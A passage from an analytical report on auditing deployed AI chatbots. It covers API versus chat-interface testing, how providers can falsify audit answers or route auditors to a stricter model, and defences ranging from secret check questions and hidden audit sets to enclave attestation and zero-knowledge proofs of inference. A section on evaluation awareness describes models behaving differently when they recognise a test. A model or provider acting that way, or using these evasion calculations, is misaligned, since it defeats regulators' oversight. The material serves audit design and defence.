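A separate correction for each model and benchmark would not be safe either. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT 5.3 Instant on the bias benchmark BBQ, using the same API name as Wang and colleagues. They found that the API scored higher than the chat interface, 81.9% to 79.1%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the chat interface scored higher, 93.9% to 91.5%. The teams drew different questions from the benchmark, and one used ChatGPT without logging in while the other used business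 accounts. The gap between 81.9% and 79.1% also falls just short of statistical significance. Even so, neither team could have safely used the other's figure to correct its own results.

The gap can also depend on whether the user turns on web search. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, Encarnación and colleagues found that the API scored 2.6 points higher than the chat interface with search off. With search on, both scored lower, but the API fell much further, leaving the chat interface 3.8 points ahead. The gap can also change over time. Grok's gap on the nationalist claim grew from 3 points to almost 70 in three months.

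This follows from the formula for the deployed system. An ordinary API test measures Q(y|x), while the product's replies depend on Q(y|h(x)) and on the filters. A score for one input doesn't determine the score for another. Two companies could build chatbots on the same endpoint, and one chatbot could flatter its users twice as often as the other even though the API score is the same for both. The auditor can find the right correction only by testing the product, and that test already measures what the correction was meant to estimate.

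### Testing the chat interface itself

The alternative is to have software operate the website as a person would, by opening a browser, typing the question, waiting for the reply and saving the page. This measures the real product, including parts that an API test misses. When Encarnación and colleagues turned on web search, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both the API and chat. With search off, 39.1% of the API's answers on SafetyBench contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% in chat. A grader that checked only for the right option would have missed both differences.

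The method is slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the providers or triggering their defences against automated traffic, and waited another two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that pace, sending the 3,000 queries needed to put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate would take 60 hours, and the 30 million needed for an upper bound of one failure a day would take 68 years.

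The automation also breaks easily. A person had to log in to each account by hand at the start of a run. The software used two signals on the page to recognise a finished reply. These signals differed between providers, and a website redesign could stop the software from working by changing them. One website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the team had to enter the text another way. If a reply stalled for ten minutes, the software opened a new chat and asked again. If the provider blocked the automation, the session ended.

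Wang and colleagues warn users of their software that terms of service may forbid automated browsing, even for research. Encarnación and colleagues stayed logged out, spaced out their requests and sent them through changing internet addresses. This helped keep the collection going, but changing addresses removes a control used in the larger study, which sent every request from the same network. Pasting prompts by hand avoids automation, but samples can be as small as 14 conversations.

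Even a successful test covers only one kind of account. Researchers generally switch off memory and start with an empty history so that others can repeat the test, but many users keep memory on and have past conversations. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations (2025)* reports that when 800 real users asked their own ChatGPT or Gemini benchmark questions, the results differed meaningfully from those of isolated API calls. An auditor who wants to know what such users see has to recruit them or build realistic histories on test accounts.

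The API is better for testing thousands of prompts, so an auditor with a limited budget can start there and then retry the prompts that caused the worst failures in the chat interface. A few dozen chat queries are enough to show which of those failures reach users. This will miss failures that occur only in the product, such as a flattering tone that comes from its system prompt, so some of the chat queries should be a random sample of ordinary questions.

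### When an API result is enough

Some claims are about the API itself. If a developer advertises a score it measured through the API, an auditor can check the score there. A software company choosing between two endpoints for its own program has no reason to care how either model behaves in its maker's app.

The same holds for an application that calls the API with settings the auditor knows, such as the bank's chatbot. The ChatGPT and Claude apps don't affect what the bank's customers read. The auditor can build complete prompts from the bank's system prompt and fee documents, send them to the same dated snapshot through the same host at the bank's temperature, and run the replies through the bank's filter. The results should also hold for the website if the bank has handed over everything its software adds. Sending a standard benchmark to that endpoint as bare questions gives much weaker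 evidence, because customers' questions always reach the model with the bank's instructions around them.

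## Can a provider answer the auditor differently from everyone else?

A provider can easily give the auditor different answers if it knows which requests are the auditor's, and an auditor who sees only those answers can't detect it. The tests in the earlier sections mostly rely on the provider treating everyone the same. To check that, an auditor needs something the provider doesn't control, such as answers from an ordinary customer's account or queries the provider can't identify as the auditor's.

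### How the provider knows

Regulators typically announce an audit, or the company can easily detect it, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The audit may run through a dedicated audit API, which the company opens only for auditors, so the company knows that every request there comes from an auditor. The company can also recognize an auditor who uses an ordinary API account, either from the name and payment card on the account or because public test sets look unlike normal traffic. The bank would need only one extra rule in its router to send requests from the regulator's account to a copy of the chatbot with a stricter filter.

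Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word "fairwashing" in 2019 for explanations that make a biased model look fair, and it now also covers a model that appears fair only during audits. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that no number of queries to an audit API can expose this second kind. The provider knows the auditor's questions and how fairness will be measured. If its real model passes, it answers truthfully. If not, it looks for a set of answers that would pass, and one exists unless every possible set fails, which would make the audit pointless. The auditor therefore measures the audit API accurately but learns nothing about the product.

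### Meta's Ad Library

The clearest documented case comes from advertising. Reuters (2025) reported, from internal documents, how Meta cleaned up the results regulators saw when they searched for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The regulators searched the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, and those in Japan treated the results as a simple test of how well the company was fighting scams.

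Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the full report, describes how Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on its last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

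Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, since the ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. The deletions were real, but they made the regulators' sample unrepresentative. If Japan had 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords found 500, deleting those 500 would bring the regulators' count to zero and leave users with the other 9,500.

Meta knew what regulators would ask, so it didn't need to give them a separate version of the library. A chatbot's provider could likewise correct the chatbot's replies to a known test set for all users. An auditor using an anonymous account would get the same corrected replies, so auditors have to keep their questions secret as well as their identity.

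A mismatch between what auditors and users see can be accidental. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, and Facebook once gave academics faulty data that undermined published research. Software faults can cause such mismatches, as Anthropic's routing bug did.

### How few answers a provider has to change

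Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider has to falsify to pass a fairness audit. Suppose the bank's model decides whether to refund overdraft fees, and a regulator wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates:

d = (share of men's requests approved) − (share of women's requests approved)

The bank passes if the size of the gap, |d|, is at most a tolerance ε, say 0.10. The regulator sends 400 requests, 200 from each group. The model approves 124 of the men's requests (62%) and 102 of the women's (51%). The gap is 0.11, so the bank fails by 0.01.

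Flipping one answer from no to yes, or from yes to no, changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group. A single flip can therefore reduce the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. The number of flips m needed to bring the gap down to the tolerance is at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

In this example, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the bank approves two more women in its answers to the regulator, the gap is exactly 0.10 and the bank passes without changing its model.

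An unbalanced audit set makes cheating easier. To hide an excess of 0.10, the bank would have to flip 20 answers in the balanced audit, but only four if 40 of the 400 requests came from women.

With 200 requests per group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.05, so an honest bank with a true gap of 0.11 could easily pass by luck. A larger audit would reduce that error but would not make the cheating easier to spot, because with 20,000 requests the bank would have to flip 100 answers, the same 0.5% of the total.

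### Secret check questions

The regulator can mix in check questions for which it already knows the model's real answer, for instance because volunteers asked them on the bank's website. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the bank flips m of n answers, a given check has a chance of m/n of being among them. The bank may recognise some checks and answer those truthfully, so let q be the probability that a check goes unrecognised. With k checks,

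chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

The table gives the result for the 400-request audit if the bank recognises none of the checks (q = 1).

| Number of checks | Two flips, hiding an excess of 0.01 | Twenty flips, hiding an excess of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |

If the bank recognises half of the checks, the 39% chance of detection falls to 22%. The formula also treats the checks as independent draws. Without that assumption, the regulator would need to know the real answers to about 310 of the 400 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two flips, and with that much information it would hardly need the audit API.

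Choosing the checks well takes less work than adding more. The bank benefits from approving women it would normally refuse, and the audit contains 98 of them. Drawing all 20 checks from those 98 raises the chance of catching two flips from 9.5% to about a third. The bank can respond by turning down two more men instead, so the regulator should include some approved men too.

### Knowing what the right answers are

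An auditor often can't find out what answer the model would give a customer, but may know the correct answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a private set of examples with correct answers. The auditor counts the provider's errors on these examples and suspects manipulation if there are more than a competent model should make.

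This works only if the honest model is accurate enough to stay below the limit and the provider doesn't know the examples. A provider that knows them can provably always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor also has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the correct answers treat the two groups exactly alike, because false answers can then close the gap without looking any less accurate.

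The researchers tried the method on census data about employment and on CelebA, the celebrity photographs behind the smile detector's model card. They manipulated the answers by applying ordinary techniques for making a model fairer, but only to the audit questions. This could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As they increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples, the gap a provider could hide in smile detection shrank towards zero, because models make few mistakes on this easy task, so false answers stand out. In the three other cases they plotted, some unfairness stayed hidden even in the largest audits. Decisions about refunds or loans are probably more like those cases, since competent people disagree about them.

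### Comparing two sources

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' paper on imperfect sources proposes the Two-Source Audit Model, which compares the audit API with a source that the provider isn't manipulating, most obviously the product's public interface. The auditor sends questions to the audit API, collects some answers from the public interface, and counts the mismatches. The auditor judges separately whether the answers are fair and whether the two sources agree.

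Even an honest provider may produce some mismatches, because the two sources don't record the same information. In the example the researchers use, a recruiter's audit API has a field for gender but its public form has only names. The auditor guesses gender from the last letter of the first name, which is right 94.2% of the time for French names. If p is the accuracy of this matching and the provider falsifies a share γ of the answers, the mismatch rates are

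honest provider: 1 − p
manipulating provider: γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The auditor flags the provider if there are more mismatches than an honest one would produce in 95% of audits.

The researchers simulated this with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It gave women a favourable prediction only 24% as often as men, while the audit required at least 80%. To appear compliant, the simulated platform had to change 32% of the unfavourable answers for women. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks it detected the manipulation every time, but had too few queries left to measure fairness with any precision.

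The 70% is hard to reconcile with the formula above. With p = 0.942 and γ = 0.32, the auditor should see about seven mismatches in 127 from an honest provider and 43 from a manipulating one, a difference the test would almost never miss. The formula may overstate this difference because the platform changed answers only for women.

The method assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor on the public interface, so the auditor has to behave like an ordinary user there. The auditor also has to measure p independently. If the bank could persuade the regulator that guessing gender from names is right only 65% of the time, the regulator would expect 35% mismatches from an honest bank and would dismiss mismatches caused by dishonest answers as guessing errors.

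Comparing a chatbot's API with its website is a poor way to look for deception, because the two can differ for honest reasons by as much as the gap in Claude Haiku 4.5's flattery scores. An auditor could make a cleaner comparison by querying the same endpoint from two accounts, one in the auditor's name and one that looks like any other customer's. If the chatbot makes a mistake in 1% of its replies to the auditor and 2% of its replies to customers, the auditor needs about 2,300 queries from each account for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

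### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues also propose a defence for audits in which the provider knows who is asking. It hides the real audit questions among many others, in four steps:

1. The regulator and the bank agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 refund requests with 1,000 from each group.
2. The bank runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers and sends the regulator a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
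3. The regulator picks 400 requests at random and fetches only their answers, by a method that doesn't tell the bank which ones it picked.
4. The regulator calculates the gap from those 400.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique from the 1990s. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0 and 1, and the regulator wants the second. The regulator writes the list 0, 1, 0, with a 1 in the position it wants, and encrypts each number. The bank multiplies every stored answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which it can do without decrypting anything. This gives an encrypted total of 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, which only the regulator can decrypt. Since the bank performs the same operation on every answer, it can't tell which one the regulator wanted. The version that Godinot and colleagues tested also lets the regulator check that the bank is using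 the answers it committed to. For a database of 128 kilobytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about a millisecond.

The bank can no longer adjust the 400 answers that count. If it flips ten of the 2,000, again 0.5%, the gap in the whole candidate set falls to 0.10, but the gap in the regulator's random sample will still be above 0.10 about half the time. With no flips, the bank would pass by luck about 41% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to flip about 80 answers, or 4%, and 20 check questions would then catch it 57% of the time, up from 9.5% with ten flips. So the protocol mainly deters a provider that wants to be sure of passing.

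Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming that the provider failed to recognise 80% of the checks. The table shows the rates for three of these combinations, each with 50 checks.

| Dataset and groups | False answers, known audit set | False answers, hidden audit set | Detection, known | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
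| COMPAS (predicting reoffending), by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech), by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. The provider hid half of its gap when it knew the audit set. When the set was hidden, the researchers wanted the provider to have an 80% chance of passing. By their conservative formula, it couldn't guarantee that chance in any of the seven cases, so they assumed it removed the whole gap, which doubles the share of false answers. A provider willing to take more risk would remove less of the gap and be harder to catch.

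The bank still knows that the 2,000 requests are for an audit, so it could run a special, fairer model on all of them. This would take no more effort than running it on 400, and only the check questions could expose it. Encrypting the questions themselves would prevent this, but running a neural network on encrypted inputs is much slower than fetching a stored answer.

### Passing without false answers

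A provider can also answer every audit question truthfully and then change its model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the new model must repeat the old one's answers to the audit questions, since the auditor could ask them again. It can behave differently on all other inputs.

How much this allows depends on the model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary answers. For a type of model that can fit any set of answers, the researchers prove that the range of gaps still possible after the audit is

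2 − (share of one group's possible inputs tested + share of the other's)

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a range of 2 means the auditor has ruled out nothing. An auditor who tests a tenth of all possible inputs from each group is left with a range of 1.8, and real audits cover far less. The formula depends only on the number of inputs tested, so no method of choosing inputs can do better than a random sample.

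The researchers then measured how much accuracy a provider would lose by choosing a model that is hard to audit. They compared about 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets. In most cases, the configuration hardest to audit came within one percentage point of the best accuracy. They conclude that a provider with high-capacity models can always game a black-box audit with little loss of accuracy. On the two larger datasets, however, the most accurate configurations were also easy to audit, so an honest provider would probably have chosen one of those. The theorem also concerns what an auditor can rule out in the future, and a random sample still measures the model correctly on the day of the audit.

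If the provider supplies data instead of answers, it can choose the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could pick a sample of its records that looks fair and still resembles the full dataset. A supervisor who can see all the records can test whether the sample was plausibly drawn at random. A regulator that wants the bank's chat logs can avoid the problem by drawing the sample itself.

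### When the model recognises the test

In all these cases, a company decides to mislead the auditor. A model may also recognise a test from the wording of the prompt and behave differently without being told to. The model's written reasoning may reveal this, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate a weakening in several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

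A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic reports there that in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, the model's internal states connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

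The defences against a deceptive provider don't help here. An artificial-looking question looks just as artificial when it comes from an anonymous account, and the model processes all 2,000 candidate requests even if the bank never learns which 400 the regulator fetched. The auditor has to make the questions more realistic, preferably by using real customers' conversations.

Two comparisons can help separate the possible causes. If the same prompts get different replies through the auditor's account and an ordinary one, something in the provider's system depends on the account. If both accounts get similar replies but realistic prompts produce worse behaviour than obvious tests of the same ability, the model may be recognising the tests. The provider could also have installed a filter that detects test questions and sends them to a more careful model, which would look the same from outside.

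### From small classifiers to language models

Most of this evidence comes from small models that sort table rows or photographs into two classes. The formulas carry over most directly when a language model does the same kind of job, such as approving refunds or flagging comments. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) audits language models used as classifiers. In one test, the rates at which a model flagged comments about Christians and about Muslims as toxic differed by 23 percentage points. Twenty honest auditors measured this gap by pooling their counts, and two dishonest ones could make the model look fair by inventing numbers. The proposed defence gives less weight to any auditor whose new figures don't fit their earlier ones. But the study assumes the provider can't tell audit queries from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't test whether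 a provider could single out the auditors.

Check questions are less effective when the model samples its answers randomly. Suppose the bank's model gives its usual answer to each of 100 checks 95% of the time. An honest bank will then show about five mismatches, and a bank that falsifies 0.5% of its answers will show only about half a mismatch more. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to repeat each check many times, through both an ordinary account and the audit API, and compare how often each answer appears.

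A chatbot's provider is also unlikely to edit individual answers, because it would be simpler to give the auditor's account a different system prompt. That could change the wording of most replies, which may be easier to detect than two flips, since a test such as Model Equality Testing can compare whole sets of replies without knowing which are false. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to spot falsified answers needed more than the answers, and they worked on small classifiers. The theorem about high-capacity models probably applies to language models, which have far more capacity than anything in the 2024 experiments. The accuracy loss of less than one point may not hold for language models, but a provider that can route requests by account can avoid any loss unless it must also prove which model computed each reply.

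Many claims about chatbots concern rare failures rather than gaps between groups. In the earlier example of forbidden promises, a regulator who presumed compliance needed at least seven failures in 3,000 queries to find against the bank. If the chatbot's true failure rate is five in 1,000, the regulator should see about 15 failures. The bank can pass by suppressing nine of them, which means changing 0.3% of its replies. A check of 100 randomly chosen questions would catch this only 26% of the time.

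The regulator would do much better with prompts that have already made the chatbot promise a refund to real customers. A bank that suppresses nine failures out of 15 would also suppress about 60% of these promises, so the regulator would catch it 99% of the time with five such prompts, if the prompts work reliably for ordinary users. Customers' complaints and screenshots are a good source of these prompts, but the regulator should first confirm through an ordinary account that each one still works.

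## Can a proof tie an output to a particular model?

A provider can send an auditor's requests to a special model because outsiders can't see which weights produced a reply. Hardware and cryptographic methods can prevent this by attaching evidence to each reply that a particular checkpoint produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The hardware method usually slows a server only modestly. Full cryptographic proofs take roughly 40 to 90 times as long as running the model, and most of the checks that need less computation either require access to the weights or allow some cheating.

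### Publishing a digest of the weights

Each method depends on a commitment. The AI company runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns it into a short code called a digest, and publishes the digest, ideally in the model card. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same digest. If the bank's supplier publishes a digest in March, it can't pass off a different checkpoint in September as the March model.

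An 8-bit copy of a model has a different digest from the 16-bit original, so a provider that serves the copy has to publish a digest for it, even if researchers disagree about whether the two are the same model.

Outsiders can't calculate the digest of a closed model. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one set of weights, so that an unchanged digest shows that the weights haven't changed. The digest doesn't show that the developer tested these weights for the card, unless the test results list the same digest.

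Cryptographic proofs often use a Merkle tree as the commitment. The provider cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The provider can later reveal one piece out of a million, with about 20 hashes that connect it to that final hash. The auditor can then check the piece without seeing the rest.

A digest only identifies a file, and a provider could publish one and run something else. The auditor also needs evidence about the computation.

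### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own software. Cai and colleagues explain how to run a language model inside one:

1. The processor starts a separate virtual machine and encrypts its memory, so the host can't read or alter what happens there. A suitable graphics chip (GPU) extends this protection to its own memory.
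2. The processor hashes the start-up code of the virtual machine. That code then checks the disk, which holds the rest of the software. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected memory. Customers who encrypt their prompts with the public key know that only this program can read them.
4. The software hashes the weights as it loads them and compares the result with the published digest.
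5. The chip signs a report of the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. This signed report is the attestation.
6. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the published source code.

The last step works only if the software is open source, but the weights can stay secret. In a real deployment, the attestation needs to cover more than the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment whose attestation also fixes the start-up commands and the digests of the configuration and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

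Cai and colleagues measured how much the TEE slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was 15.4%, and the first token took 9% to 16% longer to appear. A busy provider would care most about the 2.9% figure, though the slowdown could be different for a model that needs many chips.

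In return, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several known kinds of attack on TEEs, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. The provider often keeps the machine in its own building, which makes physical attacks easier. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the method also ties providers to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes getting around this by having a TEE check results from an ordinary, untrusted GPU.

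An attestation also shows which program ran, but not whether that program is correct. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 was a shortcut that sometimes picked the wrong tokens. An enclave running that code with the right weights would still have produced a valid attestation.

### Attesting a test score

Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves for whole audits. The auditor sends encrypted questions and grading code to the enclave, and the AI company sends encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links digests of the model, code and questions to the score, and the statement then goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the same model and score.

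This would solve a problem from the previous section, since the company can't prepare answers to questions it never sees. The auditor doesn't see the weights either.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a plain processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest it could be far smaller. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate, later design with a similar name, uses protected GPUs to link the digest of a company's secret weights to a benchmark score.

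Schnabl and colleagues had to test a 4-bit copy of the model because of memory limits. An enclave can attest that a company made the copy from a particular original, but the copy may not perform as well. The copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, though the GPU set-up also allowed longer texts. A bank that used the 16-bit model would have a genuine attestation, but of the 4-bit copy's score.

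### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof needs no special chip. It works because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of weights, called matrices, by lists of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the list (5, 6) and reports (17, 40). The right answer is (17, 39). The auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the rows of the matrix:

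2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 16), and 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151

Combining the provider's results in the same way gives 2 × 17 + 3 × 40 = 154, so the report is false. This test is called Freivalds' algorithm. If the auditor draws the random numbers from about two billion possible values and does the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, a false result passes about once in two billion attempts.

Proof systems apply the same idea to the whole model. The provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate values. A hash of these commitments supplies random numbers that the provider can't know before committing. The provider uses these numbers to combine billions of equations into a few that the auditor can check without the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, random masks also hide everything except that the statement is true.

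These proofs require exact arithmetic, while ordinary servers round their results in ways that depend on the hardware and the batch. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding step. Since the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a total that was wrong by exactly p would look right. *Sable* prevents this by also proving limits on the size of the numbers.

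The whole-number version is a slightly different model from the original Qwen2.5-32B. On ordinary text, the two models had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A provider that wanted to prove which model produced its replies would have to serve the whole-number version to customers and report that version's scores on its model card.

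The largest model with a published proof appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, produces proofs for a 4-bit version of it. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, using Solberg's account of both. The times to produce and check a single FlashProve proof come from *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose own checking system has the same name as Meta's model.

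| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or about 9 seconds each in batches of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| What it checks | Every token of the reply, the random sampling and the stopping point | By default, one token: the most likely continuation of the text |
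| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Solberg gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens a second, but nearly all of those are tokens the model reads. The default proof checks only the next token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a conventional server takes to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026) gives 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The baselines differ, so these ratios don't show which system is more efficient.

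Both are still a large advance. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. The best-known earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

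The auditor no longer has to trust the provider or a chip manufacturer, but must still trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proofs. A computer has verified the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but its developers have only tested the code. Hiding the weights also has limits. About 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open models. FlashProve's commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches. A service that proved 10 million replies a day in batches of 24 would reach that limit in less than two days.

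### Proving an audit, or a sample of replies

Proofs of individual replies can be combined to prove a test score. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a protocol that, according to Godinot and colleagues, allows an audit without revealing the model or the data. Godinot and colleagues object that such methods need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computing. Schnabl and colleagues similarly criticize the 2024 proofs of inference by South and colleagues as orders of magnitude slower.

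The cost now seems acceptable for a single test. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If each of the 500 questions in the bank's benchmark took that many tokens, including the answer, proving all the answers would cost $32 and take one GPU about 13 hours.

Proving every reply at 10 million such requests a day would require about 10,700 GPUs, at a cost of $640,000 a day, even for a model much smaller than the leading ones.

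An auditor could instead collect replies that customers have already received and ask for proofs of a random sample. If the provider diverted 1% of requests to another model, a sample of 300 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model, which the provider could not prove. The proofs would cost about $19. With a few hundred requests, the statistical tests described earlier can detect substitution only at rates far above 1%. For the proofs to work as a check, though, the provider would have to serve the whole-number model to everyone and keep the prompts, and the auditor would have to count a missing proof as a failure.

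### Cheaper checks that allow for rounding

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the calculation, but results from the same model don't match exactly. Cai and colleagues ran identical weights on two types of GPU and in two serving programs, and found small differences in the token probabilities even in a controlled experiment. A check therefore needs a tolerance that allows for rounding but still detects a different model.

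*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, has the provider store a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. A small change in the activations changes the fingerprint only slightly, whereas it would completely change an ordinary hash. The auditor runs the finished reply through the same model and accepts a small mismatch. Because the auditor already has the text, the model can process all its tokens together, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 2 kilobytes for a 250-token reply. In the researchers' tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the precision and raised no false alarms. The auditor needs the weights and the full prompt, so the method suits open models, or auditors to whom the AI company has given access.

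A method by Merbaum and colleagues lets a customer with an ordinary laptop check the output of an open model too large for the laptop to run. The server does the matrix multiplications and sends back the results. The laptop does the remaining, lighter steps and checks the server's results with a variant of Freivalds' algorithm. An error-correcting code spreads any mistake over many positions, so the laptop needs to examine only a few of them. With Llama 4 and a fast connection, a laptop produced 7 to 15 verified tokens a second, and a desktop with a small GPU produced 24 to 33. The server does almost no extra work, and the customer doesn't have to trust the server's hardware.

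For closed models, Song proposes proving a random sample of the calculation. The provider runs its normal software, records the inputs and outputs of each block of work, and commits to them. The proof then recomputes randomly chosen blocks and accepts each recorded output that matches to within a calculated rounding error. Each recomputation starts from that block's recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer of the model to the next. Song found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and similar work.

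If a share σ of the work is bad and the proof samples k blocks, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, as with the regulator's secret check questions. Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the work is bad. With 105 samples from each of three categories, a provider that does this much bad work has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection on any one attempt. The chance is this small to allow for a provider that tries an astronomical number of times. A provider could skip just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. Lowering the detection threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much checking.

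This matters less if the worry is model substitution. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, all of the computation behind those replies is wrong, so each reply fails its own proof. But Song's method still takes a lot of computation. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the work much further by revealing values only along a sampled path through the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12. The proof was about 3.4 MB and included some of the weights, which the owner of a closed model might not want to release.

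### What a valid proof leaves open

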